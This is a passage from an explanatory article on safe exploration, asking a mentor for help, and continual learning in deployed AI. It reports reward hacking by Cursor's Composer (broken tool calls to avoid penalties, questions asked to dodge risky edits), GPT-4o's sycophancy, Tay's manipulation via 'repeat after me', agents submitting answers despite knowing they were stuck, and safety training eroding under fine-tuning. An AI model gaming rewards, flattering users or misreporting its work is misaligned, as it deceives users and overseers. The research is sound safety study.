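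Safety can also depend on assumptions about measurement noise. In simulations for *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), classic methods broke the safety limit when extreme readings were more common than those methods assumed. The paper's own method stayed within the limit in those simulations and when tuning the controller of a real robot arm.

Engineers have been adapting SafeOpt to robots since *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which dropped the slope limit and treated any setting as safe if its lower confidence bound was high enough. The method then relies on the Gaussian process's kernel for its assumption about how similar neighbouring settings are, so a badly chosen kernel is as dangerous as a wrong slope limit.

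Plenty of hardware tuning uses no such method. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (September 2026) lists 57 entries in its category for hardware experiments with plain Bayesian optimisation. Plain Bayesian optimisation can be the right choice if a crash means only a failed trial, because a learner that is allowed to crash a few times can search more boldly.

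### A budget for harm

Designers usually express safety over many steps as a *constrained MDP*. Each action yields a reward $r$ and a cost $c$, such as a point for every collision. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Keeping cost separate from reward prevents the agent from accepting collisions in exchange for speed. But the constraint applies to the average cost. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in 100 satisfies the constraint, which means about 100 crashes in 10,000 trips. For irreversible errors, the budget has to be close to zero.

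To stay within the budget while learning, the agent generally needs to start with a policy that is known to be safe, preferably by a wide margin. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) gives the regret of an earlier algorithm as order $\sqrt{T}/m^2$ over $T$ episodes, where $m$ is the starting policy's margin. Ignoring constants, the regret over 10,000 episodes is 400 with a margin of 0.5 and 10,000 with a margin of 0.1. Regret grows as the margin shrinks because a policy that barely meets the limit leaves little room for experiments. Some of this regret is unavoidable, as the earlier algorithm's inventors proved that regret must be at least of order $\sqrt{T}$ divided by the largest margin that any policy achieves.

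Knowing only that a safe policy exists is much less useful than knowing one. The method in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first has to find a safe policy, and can break the safety limit while it searches. With high probability, every policy it uses after that is safe. Early violations are acceptable if they only cost money, but not if the first one can be fatal.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

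UCB1 and R-max explore because they are optimistic about rewards, but a learner that is optimistic about safety would take dangerous actions. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2025) treats rewards and safety separately. The learner gets full feedback on rewards but only noisy feedback on the safety of the action it took. It must satisfy an unknown safety limit in every round, and its regret is measured against the best policy that would always have been safe.

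In each round, the learner lists every safety rule that still fits its data. It uses these rules to form an optimistic set, the actions that at least one rule allows, and a pessimistic set, the actions that every rule allows. A standard online learning algorithm picks an action from the optimistic set. The learner then converts this choice into an action from the pessimistic set, favouring actions that would reveal more about the limit.

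Suppose a drug's toxicity is its dose times an unknown number between 0.5 and 1, and toxicity must not exceed 1. The largest certainly safe dose is then 1, though a dose as high as 2 might be safe. If the algorithm selects 2, the second step reduces it to 1. If the patient's reaction then shows that the unknown number is between 0.5 and 0.7, the largest certainly safe dose rises to about 1.43.

For linear limits like this one, Sridharan and Yoo prove a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, where an earlier method had $T^{2/3}$.

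They also prove when safe learning is impossible. If the only dose known to be safe is zero, the learner learns nothing by giving it, because a dose of zero has no toxicity whatever the drug. The pessimistic set therefore never grows, and the learner gives zero forever. More generally, no safe algorithm can be no-regret if the actions it starts with are all clearly worse than the best safe one and cannot reveal new safe actions.

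This obstacle disappears if the only requirement is that the total violation over all rounds grows slowly. But a total of order $\sqrt{T}$ could still mean about 100 serious violations in 10,000 rounds.

### A race car that learns on the track

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026) combined these ideas in a test on a real remote-controlled race car, which learned to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car started with a cautious policy trained in a simulator. The algorithm, SOOPER, hands control to that policy whenever exploring could exceed the safety limit.

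Before each action, SOOPER makes a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the car takes that action and the cautious policy then finishes the run. It adds this estimate to the cost so far. Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has used 4, ignoring discounting. If the estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the car may take the action. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, which the researchers measure by the disagreement within an ensemble.

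Between runs, the agent practises in a model learned from its data. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent receives only the reward that policy would collect from that point in a bad case. The agent therefore looks for routes that bring more reward without ever needing the takeover. A bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain helps it explore and widens the range of behaviour it can show to be safe.

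Wendl and colleagues repeated the training five times. The car ended with about twice the reward of its starting policy and satisfied the safety constraint throughout. SOOPER also stayed within the safety limit on all five tasks in a simulated comparison.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from only five training runs. A method that broke the limit in 45% of runs would still have a 5% chance of completing five without breaking it. The car also went back to a starting position after each attempt, and because it was small, it could drive again after touching a tyre. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can stay within a cost budget on real hardware, which is easier than never making an irreversible error. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem.

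### The gap between simulator and world

An agent that starts in a simulator can crash there without harm, but this gets around Heaven or Hell only if the simulator is accurate enough for what the agent learns to be safe in the real world. SOOPER's proof assumes that the starting policy is safe in every world consistent with the agent's prior knowledge. When that knowledge comes from a simulator, it includes a limit on how wrong the simulator can be.

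Suppose the simulator predicts that the car stops within 1 metre, and its designers allow for an error of 0.2 metres. They would then consider a policy safe if it brakes 1.2 metres before an obstacle. On a wet floor the car might need 1.5 metres, and it would hit the obstacle even though every calculation was correct. The designers could measure the error by driving the real car, but those drives would already have to be safe, as would the tests to measure SafeOpt's slope.

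Prior knowledge therefore has to come from outside the agent's exploration. It is easiest to find for physical quantities that change gradually, such as doses, temperatures and forces. It is much harder to find where similar actions can have very different effects. For example, two computer commands may differ by only one character, but one deletes a file and the other erases a whole disk. In such cases, and on the wet floor, the agent may have to rely on someone who recognizes the danger and can tell it what to do.

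## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A *mentor* is a person or trusted system that, when asked, shows what it would do in the current situation. In Heaven or Hell, the agent needs to ask only once. The mentor takes the action that leads to Heaven, so the agent learns what to do without trying the wrong action.

An agent that asked at every step would be as safe as its mentor, but it would save the mentor no work. The goal is for the agent to do nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, so it needs a rule for when to ask.

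### Asking when nothing similar is on record

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proposed such a rule, and Plaut and colleagues improved it in 2025. Their agent combines an ordinary online learner with a record of the mentor's answers. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It observes the present state.
2. The learner proposes an action.
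3. The agent searches its record for states in which the mentor chose that same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
4. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the agent takes the proposed action.
5. If not, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the case to its record.

The agent also asks for help in a small share of rounds picked at random and trains the learner on those answers. The learner can be a form of Hedge whose experts are candidate policies.

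Suppose a hospital program chooses between a full and a half dose of a drug, and the only thing that matters is the patient's kidney function, on a scale from 0 to 1. A doctor serves as mentor. So far the doctor has given a full dose at 0.70 and a half dose at 0.30. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the next patients might go like this:

| Kidney function | Learner proposes | Nearest full-dose case | Distance | Decision |
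|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | Full dose | 0.70 | 0.02 | Give the full dose |
| 0.50 | Full dose | 0.70 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 0.31 | Full dose | 0.70 | 0.39 | Ask |

The patient at 0.31 closely resembles the one at 0.30, who got a half dose, but that is no evidence that a full dose would be safe. The program therefore queries the doctor, who corrects the learner's mistake before it can do harm.

### What the agent has to assume

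The rule relies on *local generalization*, the assumption that what the mentor did in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance that action $a$ avoids a catastrophe in state $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. For any other state $s'$,

$$\big|\mu(s, m(s)) - \mu(s, m(s'))\big| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

If $L = 0.1$ and two patients differ by 0.05, copying the dose from one to the other adds at most 0.005 to the risk.

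Whether the assumption holds depends on how the agent describes its situation. Plaut and his co-authors give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption may fail for a description that lists only size, but it can hold for a description that places the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must be able to measure how far a state is from the states on record.

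The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class of policies that an online learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough. A finite *VC dimension* is also enough if no small region of states is too likely to come up next. The VC dimension is the largest number of states to which the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. The threshold on a line has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so only the second condition covers it.

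Without a learnable policy, even a perfectly safe mentor is not enough. The 2024 paper proves this by dividing the range of states into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives no information about the next. With 20,000 sections, a million rounds, $L = 1$ and 10,000 questions, the agent never asks about at least half the sections, so it guesses wrong in about 250,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries a risk of about 1 in 80,000, but together they bring the chance of a catastrophe to about 96%.

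### Three steps to the guarantee

When both assumptions hold, the added chance of catastrophe, summed over all rounds, goes to zero as the planned number of rounds $T$ grows. An ordinary no-regret guarantee covers only the average over rounds. The sum can shrink because $\varepsilon$ is set smaller for larger $T$, so the agent requires a closer match before it acts alone.

The proof turns an ordinary learner into a safe one in three steps. For illustration, we assume a million rounds, states described by one number, $L = 1$ and a class with Littlestone dimension 1, and ignore constants.

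If the learner saw the mentor's action in every round, it would make at most one mistake. Here it asks for help in about 31,600 rounds, or 3.2% of them, chosen at random. It may therefore repeat a mistake until an answer corrects it. This takes about 32 rounds on average, so the expected number of mistakes is at most about 32.

**From few mistakes to few catastrophes.** Because the agent searches the record first, it acts on a mistake only if the mentor took the same action in a situation within a distance of $\varepsilon$, here 0.001. Each mistake therefore adds at most 0.001 to the risk, and all 32 together add at most about 0.032. Unlike a KWIK learner, which is never allowed to be wrong, this agent can make mistakes where they add little risk.

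The step from safety to reward leaves the algorithm unchanged. Roughly, the proof treats any departure from the path the mentor would have taken as the catastrophe. Such a departure can lose at most all the remaining reward, so a total chance of departing of 0.032 means an average regret of about 0.032 per round. Regret is measured against a mentor who starts in the same state and follows their own path, so an agent that ends up in Hell counts as a failure.

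Plaut and colleagues say this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets. The 2024 version covered only the chance of catastrophe, and its bound on the number of questions was higher, at 10% of rounds in this example.

### How many questions it takes

For states described by $n$ numbers, the 2025 bound on questions is of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The share of rounds with a question is then $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and the bounds on added risk and average regret shrink at the same rate, apart from constants and logarithms:

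| Numbers describing a state | Share of rounds with a question, for a million rounds | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 3.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | $10^6$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^9$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{18}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{33}$ |

The requirement grows so fast because the mentor's answers have to cover the space of states. Ten evenly spaced examples cover a line from 0 to 1 at intervals of 0.1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes ten billion. If each state consists of ten numbers, a program running for a million rounds would ask for help in about half of them, and the bound on its added risk would still be about 53%, which is almost no protection. A patient's full medical file or a computer screen contains far more than ten numbers.

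For rich environments, the theorem shows that an agent can in principle become self-sufficient safely, but it offers little practical help. The bound covers the worst case, and an agent would need fewer answers if the states it met stayed within a small region. Plaut and colleagues also suggest starting with a record of the mentor's past decisions, which a hospital would already have. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because the version based on Hedge needs a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class. For a million rounds, the standard bound on the length of that list is 41 million for a VC dimension of 1 and $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ for a VC dimension of 2.

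### Asking when hypotheses disagree

A Bayesian agent can ask for help when its remaining hypotheses disagree, without using a measure of distance. In Kosoy (2019), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can delegate single actions to an advisor. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and the agent drops a hypothesis once its probability falls below a threshold. As in posterior sampling, the agent follows the best policy for one hypothesis drawn from its posterior. But it takes that policy's next action only if the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise it delegates.

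This is safe if the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value. Kosoy calls such an advisor "sane" if they also choose the best action with at least some small probability. For example, if a doctor picks at random among three harmless drugs, the agent can learn from the results which drug works best and outperform the doctor. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent nearly matches its mentor.

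Kosoy's agent also appears to need far fewer answers. With a discount factor of 0.999999, which gives a horizon of about a million rounds, it delegates on the order of 32 times, ignoring constants. But the constants include a factor of $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, and the regret bound is uninformative until the horizon reaches about a trillion rounds. The proof also requires finite numbers of states and actions.

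*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that imitates a demonstrator and has no reward to maximize. The agent keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and uses the most probable ones to decide when to ask for help. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose there are two such models, one predicting that a doctor gives drug A 70% of the time and drug B 30%, and the other predicting 50% for each. The agent then gives A with probability 50% and B with probability 30%, and asks the doctor with probability 20%.

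Cohen and colleagues assume that one of the agent's models matches the true demonstrator, which they concede is often unrealistic. Under this assumption, the agent never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. They prove that the chance of asking for help goes to zero, and that events that would be extremely unlikely if the demonstrator were acting remain unlikely when the agent acts. They make no assumptions about the environment, which never has to reset or repeat a state.

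In a simulation, a travel agent used the method to choose restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with 531,441 possible models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the agent asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee. It bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at about $2 \times 10^{50}$ for this example if all models start out equally likely.

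| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when | No similar state with the same action is on record | The advisor would never take the action under some remaining hypothesis | Probable models of the demonstrator disagree |
| Main assumptions | Local generalization, a learnable policy | A sane advisor, finitely many states and hypotheses | The demonstrator is among the models |
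| Guarantee | Nearly the mentor's reward | Nearly the best possible reward | Nearly the demonstrator's behaviour |
| Main computing cost | A long list of policies | A posterior over every hypothesis | A posterior over every model |

Computing a posterior over 100 hypotheses is easy, but computing one over every policy a program could carry out is usually impossible. The Bayesian methods are therefore most attractive when designers can write a short list of possibilities and trust that it includes the true one.

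### Whether language model agents know when to stop

Language model agents don't follow any of these algorithms, so they have to judge for themselves when to ask their users questions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement in 17 models with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in a pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two documents that contradict each other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it completes the normal task and refuses or asks for clarification in the altered one. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random cannot exceed 25%.

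The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the normal tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the altered tasks.

The order of the agents' actions was part of the problem. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the model had seen it in a tool's output. A better detector of unfamiliar situations would not have been enough in those cases, because the models went ahead despite having the information.

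The models were also no more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of the altered tasks that involved such actions, compared with 61.8% of those that required only a report. Newer Claude models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting but worse at abstaining.

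Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, looked at asking in particular. They took 300 tasks in programming and database queries and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. The agents could ask questions, and a language model playing the human answered only those about a missing fact. The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts:

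| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, must ask | Programming, all facts given | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, because an agent needs every missing fact to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of asking about each of four facts would get all four only 13% of the time. But the agents did miss many facts. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts and GPT-5.3-Codex about only 14%.

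Asking all the questions at the start would not have solved the problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database task but not explore the database, it asked about only 11% of the missing facts, because most gaps appear only during the work. The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

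Training can improve how models ask for help. Trinh and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, giving it 0.3 points for each useful question and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At these rates, asking a question raises the expected score if it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. They also gave the model a bonus based on the share of missing facts it uncovered. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming. The test used only 30 new tasks in each field, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Neither benchmark includes the models released in November 2026.

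The mentor can also be a stronger model. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model keeps updating its estimate of its own chance of success and hands the task over when the expected gain outweighs a fixed penalty for doing so. If the stronger model succeeds 95% of the time and the penalty is a fifth of the value of a success, the weaker model should hand over whenever its own chance is below 75%. A model that estimates its chance at 90% when it is really 50% would wrongly keep the task. The paper's regret bound depends on the accuracy of these estimates, and its simulations confirm that the method fails when the estimates are poor. It is not yet known whether current language models estimate their chances well enough.

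### When the mentor is wrong, slow or overloaded

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor, so the agent inherits the mentor's errors. If a doctor overlooks a dangerous interaction between two drugs, the program prescribes the same drugs to similar patients without asking again. The 2024 paper argues that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. Kosoy's advisor can be mediocre but must never do anything disastrous. Plaut and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy never changes, but a doctor may decide differently at the end of a night shift.

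The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. A car on a motorway travels about 60 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to take over. Asking is therefore safe only if the agent can wait safely.

The workload can be just as serious a problem. Suppose 1,000 copies of a hospital program each make 100 decisions a day, and a doctor can answer about 100 questions a day. If the program asks about 3% of its decisions, the hospitals need roughly 30 doctors to answer. If it asks about 53%, they need more than 500. Needless questions add to this load. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, between 43% and 74% of the models' questions did not concern a missing fact.

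Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent without a mentor that can always abstain, for a reward of zero. If it acts, it earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that its existing policy works in one familiar situation, and that rewards change gradually with distance from that situation. It acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting wherever the results so far prove that acting does harm. Liaw and Plaut prove that this agent is no-regret if its situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

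They also prove that an agent needs some caution, because one that always acts in the first round, however strange the situation, can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to learn and should abstain forever. A program that is allowed to decline a case can therefore abstain instead of asking a mentor, but a car in moving traffic can't, because doing nothing there is dangerous.

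### When a new situation looks familiar

An agent that doesn't recognize a situation as unfamiliar won't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues assume the agent measures distances perfectly, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem. If the hospital program's description of a patient leaves out allergies, a patient with a fatal allergy can be at distance zero from one the doctor treated safely. A misspecified Bayesian agent has the same weakness, because its hypotheses will agree if they all leave out allergies.

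The tasks in AgentAbstain are difficult because each altered task differs from a normal one in a single detail, so it would count as familiar under a measure of overall similarity. To ask for help at the right moment, an agent has to know which details matter, and it may not have learned this yet in a new field.

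## Whether a deployed system that keeps learning stays safe

A system that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one will sometimes act wrongly without asking anyone. If its developers keep training it on the cases it meets, though, it may not repeat the mistake for long. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that such training keeps the losses from distribution shift small under four conditions:

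1. No small set of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts.
2. Data from use keep arriving, so developers can train on the cases that actually occur and don't have to anticipate them.
3. Retraining keeps up with the changes.
4. The objective is good, meaning that training rewards what people really want.

Suppose an insurer uses a program to decide claims, and a flood brings in claims unlike any in the program's training data. The program decides the first of these badly, then improves after the developers train it on the results. The insurer loses some money in the meantime, but it didn't have to foresee the flood.

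### The bound on losses

Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can cost, including its later consequences. Let $k$ be the number of decisions the program makes before its training takes account of a given case. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give the resulting bound. With a perfect objective, the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with a system that always does what people want, is at most of order

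$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}.$$

If a wrong decision costs at most €50 and $k$ is 100, the bound for a million claims is $50 \times 100 \times 1{,}000$ = €5 million, or €5 per claim. For 100 million claims, the bound per claim falls to €0.50.

The proof starts from a system that makes every decision as people want and replaces its decisions with the real program's, one at a time. Each replacement adds the loss from that one decision, measured as if all later decisions were good, so the total loss is a sum of $T$ single-decision losses. Online learning algorithms keep such sums low. If the losses are convex, gradient descent guarantees a sum of order $\rho\sqrt{T}$, and the delay multiplies this bound by $k$.

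Because $k$ counts decisions, a busy system has a long delay even if its developers retrain it often. A program that decides 1,000 claims an hour and gets a new version every five hours has a $k$ of at least 5,000. The bound for a million claims is then €250 million, which is useless because a million decisions can't lose more than €50 million. Convex losses allow a better bound. The decisions can be split among 5,000 separate learners that take turns, so that each gets the result of its last decision before it makes the next. Each learner decides 200 claims, and their combined loss is at most about $5{,}000 \times 50 \times \sqrt{200}$, or €3.5 million.

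Christiano explained in an earlier Arbital essay, *Online guarantees and AI control*, that he preferred such bounds because batch guarantees rarely apply to a system in use. The cases that arise after training usually come from a different distribution than the training data.

### Whether a few decisions can matter

Christiano's earlier essay describes a predictor that concentrates its errors on the decisions that matter. Suppose human experts would get 1,000 of 10,000 predictions wrong, and 200 of the 10,000 are important. A program that is better than the experts at trivial predictions, with only 700 errors on them, could get all 200 important ones wrong and still make fewer errors overall.

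Christiano considered this behaviour very unnatural and suggested ruling it out by comparing the program with a stricter benchmark, a human who uses the program but trusts their own judgement on important predictions. That human would make about 720 errors, so the program's 900 would be a regret of 180. He found this solution unsatisfying. It also doesn't fully protect important predictions, because a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ still allows about 100 extra errors in 10,000 predictions, and all of them could fall on important ones.

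Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that copies of a model may misbehave in correlated ways, in which case thousands of small decisions could go wrong at once.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objects that online training offers no protection against a single irreversible act. Training online up to step $t$ is equivalent to training on the first $t-1$ cases and then deploying the model on the next one. The model is therefore no safer at that step than any other model with the same amount of training, and the update that follows comes too late. The act could be a global catastrophe, but disabling the training process would be enough. Hubinger adds that online learning is more dangerous than offline training because its mistakes happen in the real world rather than in a closed test environment.

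This objection is correct, but it concerns a case that Christiano's first condition excludes. If one decision could bankrupt the insurer, $\rho$ would be as large as the value of the whole company, and the bound would guarantee nothing. Christiano proposed solving the low-stakes problem first and treating catastrophes separately. In practice, the bound's usefulness depends on whether a given deployment really has low stakes.

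Buhl and colleagues try to design a system that stays safe while it keeps learning after deployment. In their plan, an AI agent does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. Two AI systems debate whether each of the agent's steps was right, a simulated human judge decides, and the developers retrain the agent on the verdicts. They use the paper only if it survives several further debates. If each of three debates had an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw, all three would miss it 0.1% of the time. But repeating the debate adds little if the debaters tend to miss the same flaws each time.

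The plan limits what any one decision can do, though a false result could still mislead the company's research. Buhl and colleagues don't think a strong safety argument of this kind is possible yet. It would need, among other things, evidence that the model did not limit its own exploration in training, and nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably. They also say this use of online training no longer works where even a few errors can cause great harm.

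### Whether retraining keeps up

Retraining can only be as fast as the feedback. In Cursor's March 2026 account, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company's coding model, Composer, gets a response from the user within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect the wait to grow to several hours or more as the model takes on longer tasks. A bank may have to wait years to learn that a loan was a mistake.

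The bound also assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano replies that imperfect optimisation would hold back any model trained this way, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He also thinks the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with neural networks having low regret online. It is therefore reasonable to expect the bound to hold for neural networks, but it hasn't been proved for them. His reply also assumes that a model that does what people want is not much harder to find by training than one that doesn't.

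Long training can also make a network slower to learn, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly the copy improved.

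All the models, which had between 5 million and 314 million parameters, eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The effect was fairly small and began later in larger models, but doubling a model's size delayed it only by a factor of about 1.8. If the trend continues, the decline would start after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion.

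*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks keep their ability to learn for longer when tasks change gradually. Gradual change may only delay the loss of this ability, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw some loss even when they mixed all eight languages from the start. Developers can avoid the loss by training a new model from scratch, but this is expensive. A more immediate concern is what a system learns while it can still learn well.

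### When users supply the objective

Online training makes a system better at whatever its objective rewards. For systems in use, that objective is often a proxy. For example, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests for working code (Rogero 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*).

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not measure how much the ratings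 contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. The user trial was a poor check on sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward. If people prefer flattery, a model that flatters them does well in both training and the trial.

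OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and knew by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The model did not learn continuously. This was an ordinary update, trained partly on user ratings. But a system that continually updated itself on the same ratings could have drifted in the same direction, without a launch to draw attention to the change.

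Users can also set out to corrupt a system. The best-known early example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website promised that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within 24 hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reports that users could make Tay repeat any sentence by writing "repeat after me", so some of its worst messages may have involved no learning, although much of the later discussion treats the episode as learning gone wrong. An online learning guarantee covers hostile inputs, but it doesn't help if hostile users also supply the feedback that defines success.

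Cursor's Composer shows that frequent training on live use can work. In a comparison with real users, training on their responses raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But the model also found two ways to exploit its rewards:

- The developers originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. Counting broken calls as failures fixed this.
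- Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it got no penalty for code it didn't write. The developers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

The first case breaks the condition that data keep arriving, because the model's own behaviour determined which failures were missing from the data. The second means that an agent that asks more questions isn't always being more cautious.

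Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are more likely in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users complain when the work is bad. This is plausible for an edit that breaks a program, but much less plausible for a security hole that nobody notices for a year or for flattery that users enjoy.

### What changes when a released model keeps learning

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release that same version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers whether those tests would still be valid if the weights kept changing during use. Suppose a coding assistant refuses to write malware when it is released. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. An assistant that learns from user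 satisfaction may therefore refuse less and less without anyone attacking it. After six months, the original safety report would no longer describe the model in use.

In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (updated February 2026), Stephanie Chan considers current evaluations too expensive to rerun continually as a model learns. She also warns that a model may adapt to tests it sees repeatedly. Models that keep notes but leave their weights unchanged are hard to test too. The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that testers can hardly reproduce months of accumulated memories before release.

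The essay also argues that a model's values could shift. A model that learns on the job gets its data from the job, rather than from a training set that developers can choose with care. People who are paid by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time, and an agent rewarded for sales might similarly become manipulative. If an agent reflects on a conflict between its goals and saves its conclusion, it may act on that conclusion in later sessions, and copies that share its memory may adopt it. All these risks are more severe if updates are unlimited and unreadable than if they are limited and stored as text. Learning on the job could also have benefits, since overseers could read an agent's notes to see what it has learned, and developers could correct bad behaviour soon after it appears.

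These claims about expiring tests and changing values are mostly arguments, and continual weight updates are still rare among the leading models. The loss of safety training is better documented. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two open models on three harmless tasks in a row (writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions) and measured how often each model complied with 240 harmful requests. Llama-3-8B's compliance rate rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5% across all six task orders, with a range of 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order.

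They also tested remedies that mix 500 safety examples into the training data for each task. One remedy trains the model to give the safe answers in the examples. Another trains it to keep its outputs on those examples close to the original model's. The table gives averages over three orders of the tasks, with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous as the second measure:

| Training | Llama complies with harmful requests | Llama refuses harmless requests | Mistral complies with harmful requests | Mistral refuses harmless requests |
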